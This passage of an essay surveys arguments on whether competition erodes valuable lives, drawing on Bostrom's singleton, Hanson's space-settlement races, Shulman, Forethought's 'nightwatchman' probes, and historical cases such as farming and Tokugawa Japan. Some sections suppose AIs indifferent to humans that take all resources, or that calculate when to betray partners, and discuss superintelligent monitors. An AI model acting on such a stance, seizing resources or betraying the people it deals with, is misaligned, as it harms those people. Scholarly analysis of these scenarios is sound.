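| 10% | 4.9% | 38% | 28% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 4.99% | 49% | 48% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

After a thousand years, eudaemonic agents are better off in a power that reserved a tenth of its wealth for them than in one that reserved half. So a modest policy can survive competition for a long time, which matters because Bostrom would settle for eudaemonic agents keeping some niche. But a power with such a policy still falls further behind its competitors every year, and in an economy of emulations this may happen much faster. Five centuries of growth at 5% a year amount to about 35 doublings, which a population that doubled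 every month would complete in about three years.

Bostrom adds that a power expecting to fall behind may cut its eudaemonic spending before any rival has overtaken it.

### Must restraint cost growth?

Bostrom grants that a policy would not put a power at a disadvantage if it also maximised that power's productivity. If policies that promote good lives do this, the first step of his argument for a singleton fails.

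Bostrom considers whether future minds might keep dancing, joking and writing poetry as signals. People do these things partly because they are hard to fake and so are reliable signs of health, intelligence or wealth, as a peacock's tail is. He doubts that future minds would keep them for this reason, because many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and emulations would reproduce by copying. Auditors could also inspect a mind directly and certify its qualities using fewer resources. Some displays are not worth preserving anyway, such as the contests in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed their own wealth.

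One reader of *Superintelligence 17* asked why, if auditing works so well, men don't already court women with an accountant's certificate. Other readers replied that the first man to try it would look odd, and that a bank statement proves wealth but not taste or social skill. This suggests that displays could outlast the need for them, but an auditor able to read minds could presumably certify taste too.

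Millidge raises a broader objection in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, where he argues that harsh competition created human values. Groups that cooperate defeat individuals who don't, so evolution produced affection, friendship and anger at cheats. Societies of AIs might develop similar values if their members had roughly equal power, met repeatedly, remembered one another's conduct and gained from trade. Their computing power would also have to be limited, because rules such as "don't steal" are shortcuts for minds that can't work out in each case whether stealing would benefit them.

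Millidge thinks advanced AIs might not meet all these conditions. They might read one another's minds or calculate exactly when to betray a partner. They could then still cooperate, but without anything a moral philosopher would call values. That outcome is close to the Mindless Outsourcers. His argument gives good reason to think that competition need not favour ruthlessness, but much less reason to think that it would preserve consciousness or play once something else could do the same job with fewer resources.

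*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise says that competition lowers costs and favours true and useful ideas. But it warns that during very rapid technological change, competition could help the most reckless companies or countries grow faster.

The most direct challenge to the first premise is that eudaemonic agents could gather resources first and act on their values later. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argues that anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to gather resources now, whatever they want them for. An agent that wants a universe full of happy people should at first expand just as fast as one that wants a universe full of its own copies. Selection would then favour patience rather than selfishness, just as patient investors end up with most of the money. In the numerical example, the protective power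 could suspend its policy, grow at 5% for 500 years and resume it with half the world's wealth.

Waiting works only if there is a date after which the power can safely stop competing. If its rivals are still competing when it resumes its policy, it begins to fall behind again. Everyone who lives in the meantime also leads the life of all work and no fun. Waiting makes more sense in a race that ends, as the race for unclaimed stars might.

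The power's values would also have to survive the wait. Christiano thinks that machines could pass on their goals far more accurately than people or human organisations do. A commenter on the post objected that minds with such stable goals might be too inefficient to survive competition, even if they could survive as a singleton. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Robin Hanson collects evidence that long-term plans usually fail. Big, slow projects lose to quick experiments, and people who build fortunes don't pass the habit on to their grandchildren. But all his examples come from people and their organisations, and Christiano expects machines to pass on values much better than these do.

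Selection for patience does not guarantee that kind values will prevail, either. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, shows this in reply to Christiano with a model based on the replicator equation, in which a group's share rises when it spreads faster than average. If well-meaning long-term planners start as 1% of a population and spread at a rate 50% higher than everyone else's, they make up 60% within ten years. Crawford then adds a group of fanatics who also care about the distant future. They start at only 0.2% but spread at a rate 20% higher than the planners', and the planners' share now peaks at just over 20% before declining. Crawford chose these rates for illustration and concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage permanently.

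### Must rivals expand at its expense?

In the example, the taxing power falls from 50% to 8% of the world's wealth over the 500 years, even though it becomes about 3.6 billion times richer, because its rival becomes 39 billion times richer. If the taxing power's borders are secure, its eudaemonic agents never die out, and only their share of the world's wealth shrinks.

So the fourth premise combines two claims. For eudaemonic life to disappear, the faster-growing power must be able to conquer the slower one, buy it out or otherwise force it to change. This might be impossible if defence were much easier than attack. Assadi gives such a defensive advantage as one alternative to a singleton.

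The rival needs only room to grow for the eudaemonic share to shrink. But growth of several billionfold can't continue indefinitely on a fixed stock of matter and energy. Once the powers had claimed everything within reach and used it as efficiently as physics allowed, a power that could defend its territory would keep its share, however its people chose to live. Bostrom's argument is stronger while unclaimed resources remain. He acknowledges that strict property rights might confine the damage to things that eudaemonic agents never owned, but the faster growers would reach most of the unclaimed resources first.

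### Would permanent alliances protect the weak?

Bostrom himself raises an objection to the idea that the less efficient type must die out. Advanced agents, unlike plants and animals, can negotiate. A general war for resources would probably be fought between mixed coalitions that bid for new members, rather than between the eudaemonic agents and all the others. Human alliances shift, but advanced agents might be able to make permanent commitments and prove it, perhaps by letting others scan their minds and control their motives. Eudaemonic agents who joined the winning side on good terms would then be safe for ever, because their stronger partners could not go back on the deal.

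Mohseni points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed. In the simplest version of his model, an AI that doesn't care about humans has all the resources if there is no agreement, and it loses nothing from conflict. Suppose humans need a fifth of the world's resources to live as well as they did before AI, and that this share is also enough to keep them productive. Then both sides can gain from a deal only if the AI would lose more than a fifth of its output without human help. Eudaemonic agents would face the same difficulty, because they could demand less as their contribution shrank.

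Eudaemonic agents would therefore have to bargain early, while others still needed them. An early bargain is ordinarily worth little, because a party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep the terms once it is stronger. A technology for making permanent commitments would solve that problem if it arrived while eudaemonic agents still had something to offer.

Bostrom concludes that the winning alliance would be a kind of singleton, and that people could reach the same result with less bloodshed by creating one directly. The alliance would be a singleton even on a narrow definition if no member could leave and no outsider could threaten it. But two or more permanent alliances might survive, and each could protect its weaker members only by giving up some growth. Selection would then continue among the alliances, unless they were secure against one another or agreed on limits among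 themselves.

### The danger of a permanent bad regime

Bostrom notes that a singleton would have to not only defeat its rivals but also regulate its own population so that no internal development could overturn its constitution. He suggests separate tax codes for eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents, perhaps with a ban on creating the most dangerous types. The singleton could still allow experiments, because it would remain able to step in if one went wrong.

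A bad government could use the same abilities to stay in power. Bostrom admits that creating a singleton would reduce some risks but might increase others, including the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent. In his 2005 note on singletons, he explains that surveillance and mind control might let such a regime last by stopping internal challenges before they began. He suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it. But a regime able to shut those societies down could do so at any time.

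Bostrom treats what to do now as a separate question. Even if unchecked evolution leads to disaster and only a singleton could prevent it, he doesn't conclude that anyone should start building one.

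## Settlers competing for unclaimed stars

Bostrom's argument is strongest while resources remain unclaimed, and nearly all unclaimed resources are in space. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Robin Hanson (1998) modelled settlers with varied aims spreading outwards from one star when nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star. He concluded that competition for speed would eventually determine how the leading settlers live, whatever the first settlers wanted.

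### Hanson's model of the frontier

In the model, an *oasis* is any concentrated store of resources, such as a star, and a *seed* is a craft that can found a colony there. The first seed to land keeps the oasis. Each colony decides how long to grow before launching seeds, how fast and sturdy to make them, and how far to send them. Many seeds fail on the way, through internal faults or collisions with dust. The number that a colony can expect to arrive is

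G = R / (C × A)

where R is what the colony can spend after paying for its launching equipment, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number that must set out for one to survive. R rises the longer the colony grows, C rises with the speed and sturdiness of the seeds, and A rises with the distance they fly.

If a colony grows for s years and its seeds then fly a distance x at speed v, a generation lasts T = s + x/v years, and the lineage advances at an average speed of x/T. The lineages that maximize x/T while keeping G at 1 or more stay at the frontier.

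At that maximum, G is exactly 1, so a frontier colony founds only one new colony on average, whether it launches ten seeds or ten trillion. If two seeds from each colony survived on average, a lineage could launch a little earlier or fly a little farther, still replace itself, and pull ahead. Selection continues until no lineage can gain this way.

The table gives an invented example in which seeds fly at half the speed of light and half of them fail every 10 light years.

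| Years of growth | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives (light years) | Years per generation | Average speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 40 | 130 | 0.308 |
| 100 | 1,024 | 100 | 300 | 0.333 |
| 200 | 65,536 | 160 | 520 | 0.308 |

After 100,000 years, the lineage whose colonies wait 100 years before launching is about 2,600 light years ahead of both the lineage that waits 50 years and the one that waits 200. Colonies that launch after 50 years have to stop too often, and those that wait 200 years spend too long growing. If some colonies in the leading lineage kept half their resources for their own enjoyment, they would launch 512 seeds each, and their descendants would fall about 1,200 light years behind the frontier over the same period, though they might be content with that.

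If the risk per light year is constant, frontier colonies launch seeds only after their growth has begun to slow. Hanson infers that settlers following this strategy would not leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth here slowed. Sturdiness is also extremely valuable, because halving the risk reduces the number of seeds needed to its square root, so a million seeds that face half the risk are as effective as a trillion ordinary ones.

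### What the race burns

Hanson compares the race to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Frontier colonies use whatever supports rapid growth. Collecting most of a star's light or extracting its mass may not be worth the delay. Colonists who fall behind also hurry on if they keep their ancestors' preferences, so few stay to build anything lasting.

A region that the wave had passed through would therefore contain few inhabitants and vast unused resources. Hanson thought this might be consistent with what astronomers see around us. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light.

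The paper's title suggests that the settlers would destroy most of what they reached, but Hanson doesn't estimate how much. His equations are consistent with a loss of nearly everything, or of less than a millionth if the settlers took only the energy they could collect quickly. Slower settlers could follow and use what the first had left. If they moved at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, they would have reached less than half the volume it had.

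### The era when coordination is still possible

Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) describes life near the edge of a wave of interstellar colonization a million years from now. His assumptions include that technology has stopped improving and is available to almost everyone, and that colonies gain little from developing neighbouring oases together. He gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. In this scenario, frontier colonists spend almost nothing on luxuries, although Hanson thinks they could still find value and happiness in their hard lives.

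This outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during what he calls a crucial era, which begins when competitive settlement of other stars first becomes possible. At one extreme, a strong central government might ensure for a million years that all colonists had nearly the same personality. Each colonist would also have to prevent wider variation in its neighbours, its descendants and its own future self. Settlement would then be slow if all the colonists wanted it to be.

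While the economy around Earth is still growing or innovating rapidly, a government based there can overrun an unauthorised colony by later sending richer and better-equipped forces. Once growth and innovation slow, pursuers no longer have better equipment, and weapons fired from far away are easier to dodge. If enough colonists with sufficiently varied personalities have escaped by then, the government can no longer threaten or reward them effectively.

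Hanson suggests that competition at the frontier might favour cooperative groups of related colonists, which he calls "threads". Members of a thread would keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. The threads that advanced best would slowly take over more of the frontier. Selection would then act on groups as well as single colonies, and could favour generosity within a group without slowing the race between groups.

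Selection has much less influence over colonists who stay behind. In the invented example, a colony that kept back a thousandth of its resources would set its lineage back by less than two light years over 100,000 years. If a few colonists stayed at some oases, they could develop them and resettle the empty ones nearby. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can repel invaders with fewer resources than an invasion would take, so these colonists could remain indefinitely. Their way of life would depend on choices that their ancestors made for reasons largely unrelated to the race. Most of the settled volume eventually lies far behind the frontier, so even if competition determined how colonists live at the frontier, it could leave the way of life almost everywhere else undetermined.

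### Catching settlers who slip ahead

The computer engineer Wei Dai asked how the 1998 model would change if somebody could enforce property rights. Dai thought perfect rights would make matters simple, because the colonists could divide up the stars before leaving home and then each settle their share at whatever pace they liked. In the email *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) replied that any effective property rights would slow settlement and so give some settlers a reason to slip ahead. The resources needed to catch them would rise roughly exponentially with their lead.

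The figures in the table show why. The leading lineage advances at a third of light speed, including its stops to grow. Pursuers flying nonstop at half of light speed would gain one light year on it for every three they covered. To close a gap of 100 light years, they would have to fly 300, and about a billion seeds would have to set out for one to arrive. A gap of 200 light years would require about a billion billion seeds. Even then, the settlers they caught might have launched new seeds years earlier, to unknown destinations.

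Dai proposed leaving enforcement to other colonists in the same area, who would attack the descendants of violators wherever they met them. Hanson answered that these colonists would have to treat every probe that could not prove its ancestry as an outlaw, and that outlaws who stayed ahead of the law-abiding colonists might not care. Dai also suggested that violations might occur only at the borders between large regions, each settled by colonists with a common ancestry. Hanson granted that common ancestry might make rights easier to enforce within a region. But the colonists of each region would still fear falling behind their neighbours, so the pressure for speed would remain. This applies Bostrom's argument about selection returning among the powers to regions of space.

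### Patient settlers

The researcher Carl Shulman replied to Hanson in 2012 that settlers with good aims could be almost as fast as settlers who care only about expansion. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to spread at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want star systems full of people leading rich and happy lives, while the "Locusts" want only to expand as quickly as possible. As in Christiano's argument for patience, the Eudaimonians can put off creating good lives until the race is over. Until they reach the most distant galaxies available, they too can travel at nearly the maximum speed.

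A probe able to build a colony must already carry an AI, star maps and a large technical library. Shulman estimated that instructions about what to do after the race might increase this information by a billionth, and that carrying them might slow the probe by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, a distance light covers in about four days. Chance differences in the spacing of stars or in collisions with debris would affect their progress far more.

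The estimate of a trillionth is a guess, and the penalty could be larger. To see how much larger, suppose the Eudaimonians start 10 light years closer than the Locusts to the galaxies that both want.

| Loss of speed | Distance the Eudaimonians lose over 10 billion light years | Distance at which the Locusts catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 million light years | 1,000 light years |
| One part in a million | 10,000 light years | 10 million light years |
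| One part in a billion | 10 light years | 10 billion light years |
| One part in a trillion | 0.01 light years | 10 trillion light years |

Shulman's figure leaves room for an error of a factor of a thousand. But the Eudaimonians can use almost none of their resources for their aims while they race. In the earlier example, setting aside a thousandth of a colony's resources slows the lineage by about one part in 20,000, so the Locusts would catch up after about 200,000 light years. The Eudaimonians could therefore win a galaxy like ours, but not distant ones.

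The supply of unclaimed resources is limited because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. Shulman put the limit at a few billion light years. Without a limit, even a penalty of a trillionth would eventually be decisive. He also expected the incentive to waste resources to weaken towards the end, since extra speed is worth little when few oases remain. The Eudaimonians could then stop burning fuel and start using the resources they held.

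Their aims would have to survive the journey. Like Christiano, Shulman expected machines to preserve their aims well, because computers can correct copying errors. This protection is essential, because a probe that lost its instructions to create good lives would fly just as fast and so would not fall behind in the race.

Shulman's argument weakens Bostrom's claim that good aims cannot survive without a singleton. But patient settlers join the race rather than control it, and they waste as much as their rivals do until it ends.

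### How much speed is worth buying

Near the speed of light, extra energy adds very little speed. Accelerating a probe to 99.9% of light speed takes about 3.5 times as much energy as accelerating it to 99%, and gets it to a star 100 light years away 11 months earlier. Reaching 99.99% takes more than three times as much energy as reaching 99.9% and saves only another 33 days. Faster probes also collide with dust more violently and need more fuel to slow down at their destination.

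A 33-day lead might still be very valuable if the first to land keeps the star. A power could also spend its energy on more probes instead of faster ones. Suppose two powers each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, and each wins a share of it equal to its share of their combined spending. In a standard model of such contests, each does best to spend half of what it owns. They then split the second galaxy equally, which they could have done without spending anything, and have used up a quarter of the two galaxies' combined resources.

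This result assumes that settlers can turn most of a galaxy's resources into probes before the frontier moves on. According to Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay on governing settlements in space, it is unclear whether anyone could harvest most of a star's energy quickly enough to use it in the race. If nobody could, most of the energy would remain after the race.

Hanson's evolutionary argument also requires many generations of colonies. Crossing a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in hops of 100 light years takes 1,000 generations, which gives selection plenty of time to act. If probes could fly 50,000 light years at a time, the crossing would take only two generations, and the race would mostly select among the types of settler that existed at the start. Hanson's 2008 chapter rules out reliable single voyages of a million light years, but not of 50,000.

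### Defence after the race

Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an analysis by Beren Millidge of a war between two galaxies 2.5 million light years apart. Each side has reached the limits of technology and uses the energy of every star it holds. An attacker's lasers arrive without warning, but the attacker has to aim them using information that will be five million years old when they hit. They could destroy planets, whose orbits are predictable, but not billions of habitats moving at random. Projectiles can steer towards moving targets, but at 90% of light speed they could give the defender about 250,000 years' warning, and a slight push is enough to make them miss. An invasion fleet would have to slow down in full view of the defender.

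Wiblin concludes that well-prepared defenders have a strong advantage, so whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. This supports the second half of Shulman's plan, because the Eudaimonians could stop competing without losing what they had. It also makes the first half more urgent, because if nobody can later take a galaxy from its first settlers, whoever settles it during a phase of a few million years may own it for billions. A young colony around one star would not yet have the same protection.

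Defence also protects settlers who break the law. A central government that could not conquer a well-defended galaxy could not punish its inhabitants either, so it would have to enforce its laws before or during settlement.

### A law that travels with the settlers

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom proposes that a singleton delay expansion into space until it can be sure that every colonist will obey its basic law. A single defection could start a race that the singleton could not stop.

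A singleton would lose very little by waiting. If its probes could eventually reach everything within 10 billion light years at nearly the speed of light, waiting a million years would reduce the volume they reached by about 0.03%, ignoring the expansion of the universe. The same delay would be disastrous for a power whose rivals had already left, because they could claim the stars first.

Forethought develops a suggestion from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for making the law reliable. Every probe would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state, which only protects people and their property and enforces contracts. The nightwatchman would remain stronger than anyone else in the colony and monitor the colony's industry and new AI systems. It would block any probe launch that broke rules against racing or didn't include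 a copy of the nightwatchman. Otherwise the inhabitants would govern themselves.

The essay rejects punishment after the fact because neighbouring galaxies might not learn of a violation for millions of years, and each would prefer that others spend the resources to respond. Apart from the danger of racing, a single star system might create suffering on an enormous scale, or destroy everything within reach if physics allows it, for instance by triggering a change in the vacuum of space that spreads at the speed of light.

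With so many colonies, even tiny failure rates matter. If settlers occupied a billion galaxies with a million inhabited systems each, and each system had one chance in a trillion of defecting, about a thousand systems would defect. Identical nightwatchmen might avoid such scattered failures, but they would all share any flaw. Several designs would protect against a shared flaw but make it more likely that at least one design was faulty. The Forethought researchers would probably oppose the scheme if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow code.

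Such an arrangement would be a singleton even though no central government could direct distant colonies in time. The nightwatchmen would enforce one law everywhere, and no colony could leave or overrule them. The colonies could vote to change the code, but the new version would take millions of years to reach other galaxies, and a bad code might become permanent. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once settlers had occupied every reachable system and the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. A disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread to others, but nobody would be left to prevent cruelty within each galaxy.

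## Competition between human societies in history

In Hanson's model, settlers race for empty stars. On Earth, most good land was already inhabited, so a new way of life could spread only if its followers displaced the inhabitants, grew faster than them or led them to copy it. In the Price equation applied to societies, displacement and faster growth count as selection. Copying falls under the other term, which covers change within each society, although people often copy because they fear a rival.

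### The spread of farming

Until about 12,000 years ago, everyone lived by hunting and gathering. Assadi argues that nobody chose to end this way of life. Farming produced more food on the same land, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win when growth brought them into conflict with hunter-gatherers. The losers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. The top-level actors were bands and villages, which differed in how they got their food, and no authority could have kept farmers out of a region.

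The farmers' advantage could have been tiny. If they and their neighbours started with equal numbers and the farmers' population grew just 0.1% a year faster, the farmers would outnumber their neighbours by nearly 150 to 1 after 5,000 years.

Assadi cites a 1991 study by Robert Sokal and colleagues, who found that genetic differences among living Europeans partly follow the route by which farming spread from the Near East. This suggests that farmers moved, not just their seeds and methods. Ancient DNA has since strengthened the case for Europe, where the first farmers descended mainly from people in Anatolia, in what is now Turkey. Later farming communities had more hunter-gatherer ancestry than the first ones, so the farmers didn't wipe out the hunter-gatherers completely. Within the Near East, farming probably spread more by copying than by conquest, because the early farmers of Anatolia,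 the Levant and Iran were genetically distinct and each group descended largely from local hunter-gatherers.

Assadi relies on reviews of skeletal evidence for the claim that early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than hunter-gatherers. In many regions farmers' skeletons are shorter and show more tooth decay and more signs of anaemia and infection, though the size of the decline in health varies with place and crop. This evidence is hard to interpret because illness takes time to mark bone, so an unmarked skeleton may belong to somebody who fell ill and died quickly. Even if farmers were less healthy, they could have multiplied faster, probably because women in settled communities had children at shorter intervals.

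Some explanations of why people took up farming don't involve rivalry between societies. The climate became warmer and steadier after the last ice age, which made harvests more reliable. Growing populations may also have used up the best wild foods. Each household might then have chosen to plant a little more, without foreseeing where this would lead, until there were too many people to go back to living by hunting. This could have happened even to a society alone on an island.

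These explanations account better for why farming began than for why so few people avoided it. Groups that preferred hunting could have ignored the trap as long as they kept their land, and competition explains why most of them lost it. Assadi is fairly cautious, calling competition between communities "at least a plausible interpretation" of the genetic results.

### Divided Europe and unified China

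The sociologist Charles Tilly counted roughly 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. China was under one government for much of its history, whereas Europe had many top-level actors with different laws, religions, taxes and armies, and the stronger ones absorbed the weaker. As their number fell, chance probably mattered more. By the rough rule for small populations, an advantage has to exceed 0.2% to outweigh luck among 500 actors, and 4% among 25.

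Jared Diamond popularised the idea that "fractured land" (mountain barriers, peninsulas and indented coasts) kept Europe divided. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) tests this with a simulation of Eurasia between 1000 BCE and 1500 CE. Each small cell of the map starts as an independent state. Neighbouring states fight, and the one with more productive land is more likely to win and annex territory. Mountains, seas and harsh climates make conquest harder, and conquered cells can break away again.

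In simulations, China tends to unify and Europe tends to stay divided. Either obstacles in the terrain or differences in how productive the land is can produce this contrast alone. Northern China had a large core of very productive land, and whoever controlled that core had the resources to conquer the rest.

The economic historian Philip Hoffman had objected to the fractured-land idea on the grounds that China is more mountainous than Europe. The simulation suggests that the position of the mountains matters more than their number. The Alps and Pyrenees separate productive regions, whereas no such barrier crosses the North China Plain.

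The simulated states have no religions, languages or systems of administration, so the simulation shows that the contrast could have arisen without them. Even so, a shared written language and a trained civil service may well have helped to reunify China after each collapse. If the simulation is even roughly right, whether a region had one top-level actor or hundreds depended partly on geography.

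Many writers credit Europe's economic rise to rivalry between its states. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, in slides from 2020, trace the view from Montesquieu in 1748 to the historians Eric Jones, Joel Mokyr and Walter Scheidel. An inventor or heretic rejected by one European ruler could try another. Portugal turned Columbus down before Spain paid for his voyage. In China, one court's decision was enough to end Zheng He's naval expeditions in the fifteenth century. Rivalry also made it riskier to refuse a useful invention, since a neighbour might adopt it.

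There are several reasons to doubt that rivalry was the main cause. Europe was divided for about a thousand years after the fall of Rome without sustained economic growth, and India was also divided for long periods but did not industrialise first. Wars between rivals destroyed much of what the rivals had built. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as the richest parts of Europe until around 1800, and that Britain pulled ahead largely because it had conveniently located coal and access to land in the Americas.

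*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay on the blog Nothing Human, points to the odd coincidences that made the steam engine profitable in Britain. It suggests that history may have produced only one exceptionally innovative culture, and that other states had to copy it by 1870 or lose to it. If so, rivalry did more to spread innovation than to create it. Comparing Europe with China can't settle the question, because the two regions differed in many ways besides their number of states.

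### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Japan was once as competitive as Europe. European-style guns arrived by 1543, during a period of civil war that lasted more than a century, and regional lords raced to acquire them. According to *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026), soldiers with firearms made up about 30% of the Japanese forces that invaded Korea in the 1590s. The Tokugawa family then won the civil wars and set up a military government, the shogunate. It defeated the last of its early enemies in 1615 and crushed a rebellion in 1637–38. Japan then had no serious civil war for over two centuries.

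The lords kept their domains and their own soldiers, but the shogunate made it very hard for them to prepare for war. They had to spend much of their time in the capital, Edo, at great expense, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. In 1607 the shogunate made Nagahama the only authorised centre of gun production. It later paid the gunsmiths there a stipend whether or not they made guns, so that they would have no reason to sell to anyone else. In Sakai, another centre, output fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to at most 500 a year by about 1700. During the 1630s the shogunate also expelled the Portuguese, restricted foreign trade to a few partners and banned Japanese from travelling abroad.

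Noel Perrin, a professor of English, made this episode famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), which claimed that Japan became almost free of guns after 1637. Enomoto (2018) reports in *Giving Up the Gun?* that Japanese historians reject this claim. Villagers in major parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 and warriors had only 200. One lord confiscated 324 guns after the rebellion of 1637–38, but his successor returned them almost at once. Galindo García cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation during the whole period.

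The way people used guns changed. Villagers fired them to scare boar and deer away from their crops. By an informal understanding, lords and villagers did not shoot at each other, even during protests. Warriors practised marksmanship as a martial art and carried decorated guns in processions. Neither use required a better weapon, and guns hardly improved. The Japanese knew of flintlocks from 1643, but these remained only diplomatic gifts and objects of study.

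Perrin was wrong about gun possession, but the shogunate did largely stop the arms race. Lords still differed in wealth and military skill, but none could use better weapons to take his neighbour's land, so selection no longer favoured whoever armed fastest. Within Japan the shogunate looked something like a singleton, though a loose one, because lords often only pretended to obey its edicts. It also depended on having no strong enemies nearby, whereas Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to have the power to prevent external threats.

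This became obvious in the nineteenth century. Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42, and some Japanese then took up Western gunnery. In 1853 American warships under Matthew Perry entered Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. Lecture slides by the historian Toru Hoya describe the rearmament that followed. In 1855 the shogunate planned to make 10,000 muskets at a new armoury in Edo, and gunnery teachers working under contract had made 8,000 by 1861. By then rifles were replacing such muskets. In a shooting test that Hoya cites, men hit a large target 400 yards away with 4.5% of their musket shots and 52.5% of their rifle shots. At a contest in 1865, masters of the old Japanese matchlock mostly missed a metal plate at 200 yards or left faint marks on it, while an eleven-year-old boy with an American breech-loading rifle drove every bullet halfway through the plate.

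Competition from abroad restarted competition within Japan. The shogunate could not meet the foreign threat without arming the lords, so it had to let them grow strong enough to threaten it. One domain, Satsuma, bought more than 6,500 guns through Nagasaki in about two years. Satsuma and its ally Choshu led the forces that overthrew the shogunate in 1868. In *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition*, Howell (2023) argues that new weapons and military reforms helped accelerate the shogunate's collapse.

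Japan's experience under the shogunate fits Bostrom's claim that a power that restrains itself will fall behind rivals it can't overrule, although Japan took more than two hundred years to fall behind. The shogunate restrained the arms race mainly to stay in power. Japan itself survived by quickly copying its rivals, and by 1873 it had begun to conscript a national army.

### What rivals correct

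Bostrom points out that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to correct it in this way. In a world of many states, invasion, emigration or imitation can correct a failing state, and the example of more successful societies may even inspire a revolution there. If the Tokugawa had ruled the whole world, no foreign ships would have arrived and there would have been no better rifles to buy.

A singleton's own people might still correct it through elections, criticism or scientific research, unless it suppressed these too. The shogunate limited such internal correction by restricting travel and foreign contact, which is partly why the eventual correction was so abrupt.

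The ways rivalry corrects societies don't all favor the same changes. Invasion corrects military weakness, which is a poor measure of bad government. A cruel state with a strong army may escape invasion for centuries. If farmers really were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, rivalry replaced a way of life that was better for the people who lived it. Emigration and imitation are better measures because they depend partly on what people want, although people also copy things only to avoid defeat, as the Japanese did with rifles. Rivalry therefore protects best against failures that make a society poor or weak.

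### Hanson on cultural drift

Robin Hanson argues that the world is losing this protection even without a world government. In *Our Big Oops*, he claims that cultures stay well adapted only if there is enough variety and selection among them to outweigh changes in their surroundings and changes that arise within them for no adaptive reason. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. War, famine and disease struck them often, and when one went wrong, its neighbours soon replaced it. States then merged these cultures into a few hundred national ones, which the world's elites have since merged into a single dominant culture. Because people are now richer, healthier and more peaceful, cultures hardly ever die. Meanwhile the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and activists keep changing cultural norms with, Hanson thinks, few adaptive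 pressures to guide them.

Hanson calls the result cultural drift. He uses "drift" more broadly than geneticists do, to cover predictable changes, such as a return to habits that farming cultures had suppressed, as well as random ones. The argument applies to norms that an individual can't easily change alone, like those about marriage and children. Technology and business practices still vary and improve quickly. The distinction has a parallel in biology, where many small species evolve new basic designs faster than one large species does, however much variety the large one contains.

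Hanson's main evidence is falling birth rates. He expects world population and the economy to shrink and innovation to stop. Small, isolated religious groups such as the Amish, which double about every twenty years, would then come to dominate the world within a few centuries. The arithmetic is right if nothing changes, since a group of 400,000 growing at that rate would number 13 billion after 300 years.

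If Hanson is right, having many top-level actors does not guarantee selection among cultures, because nearly 200 sovereign states could share one set of norms.

Survey evidence suggests that countries' values have moved apart rather than merged. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries' average answers moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions studied. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. The divergence remained when the analysis included only countries that had taken part repeatedly, though on the most divided questions it levelled off in the later surveys.

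Hanson could reply that his argument is about elites, while the surveys sampled whole populations. He could also say that forty years of divergence may not make up for the loss of thousands of peasant cultures. Jackson and Medvedev also found that countries in the same region became more alike, which is consistent with a few large cultural blocs.

Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, gives evidence that cultures are both diverging and converging. Variation across all 40 questions rose by 28%. Within China, the difference in family life between rice-growing and wheat-growing provinces grew between 1982 and 2020, even though both became far richer. Talhelm suggests that wealth can give people the means to live out differences they already had. But by one estimate a language dies every ten days, and modernization lowers birth rates almost everywhere, so convergence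 is strongest in fertility, the behaviour that Hanson worries about most.

*Considerations on Cultural Drift* largely accepts Hanson's diagnosis but questions his forecast that innovation will collapse. That forecast relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer ideas, and Charles Jones, who built one of them, says its results are not a forecast. The anthropologist Robert Boyd thinks scientific institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. Hanson answers that Boyd doesn't know the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep the economy growing. He doubted that it would arrive within the 50 to 100 years he thought were left, but that now looks more likely than it did when he wrote.

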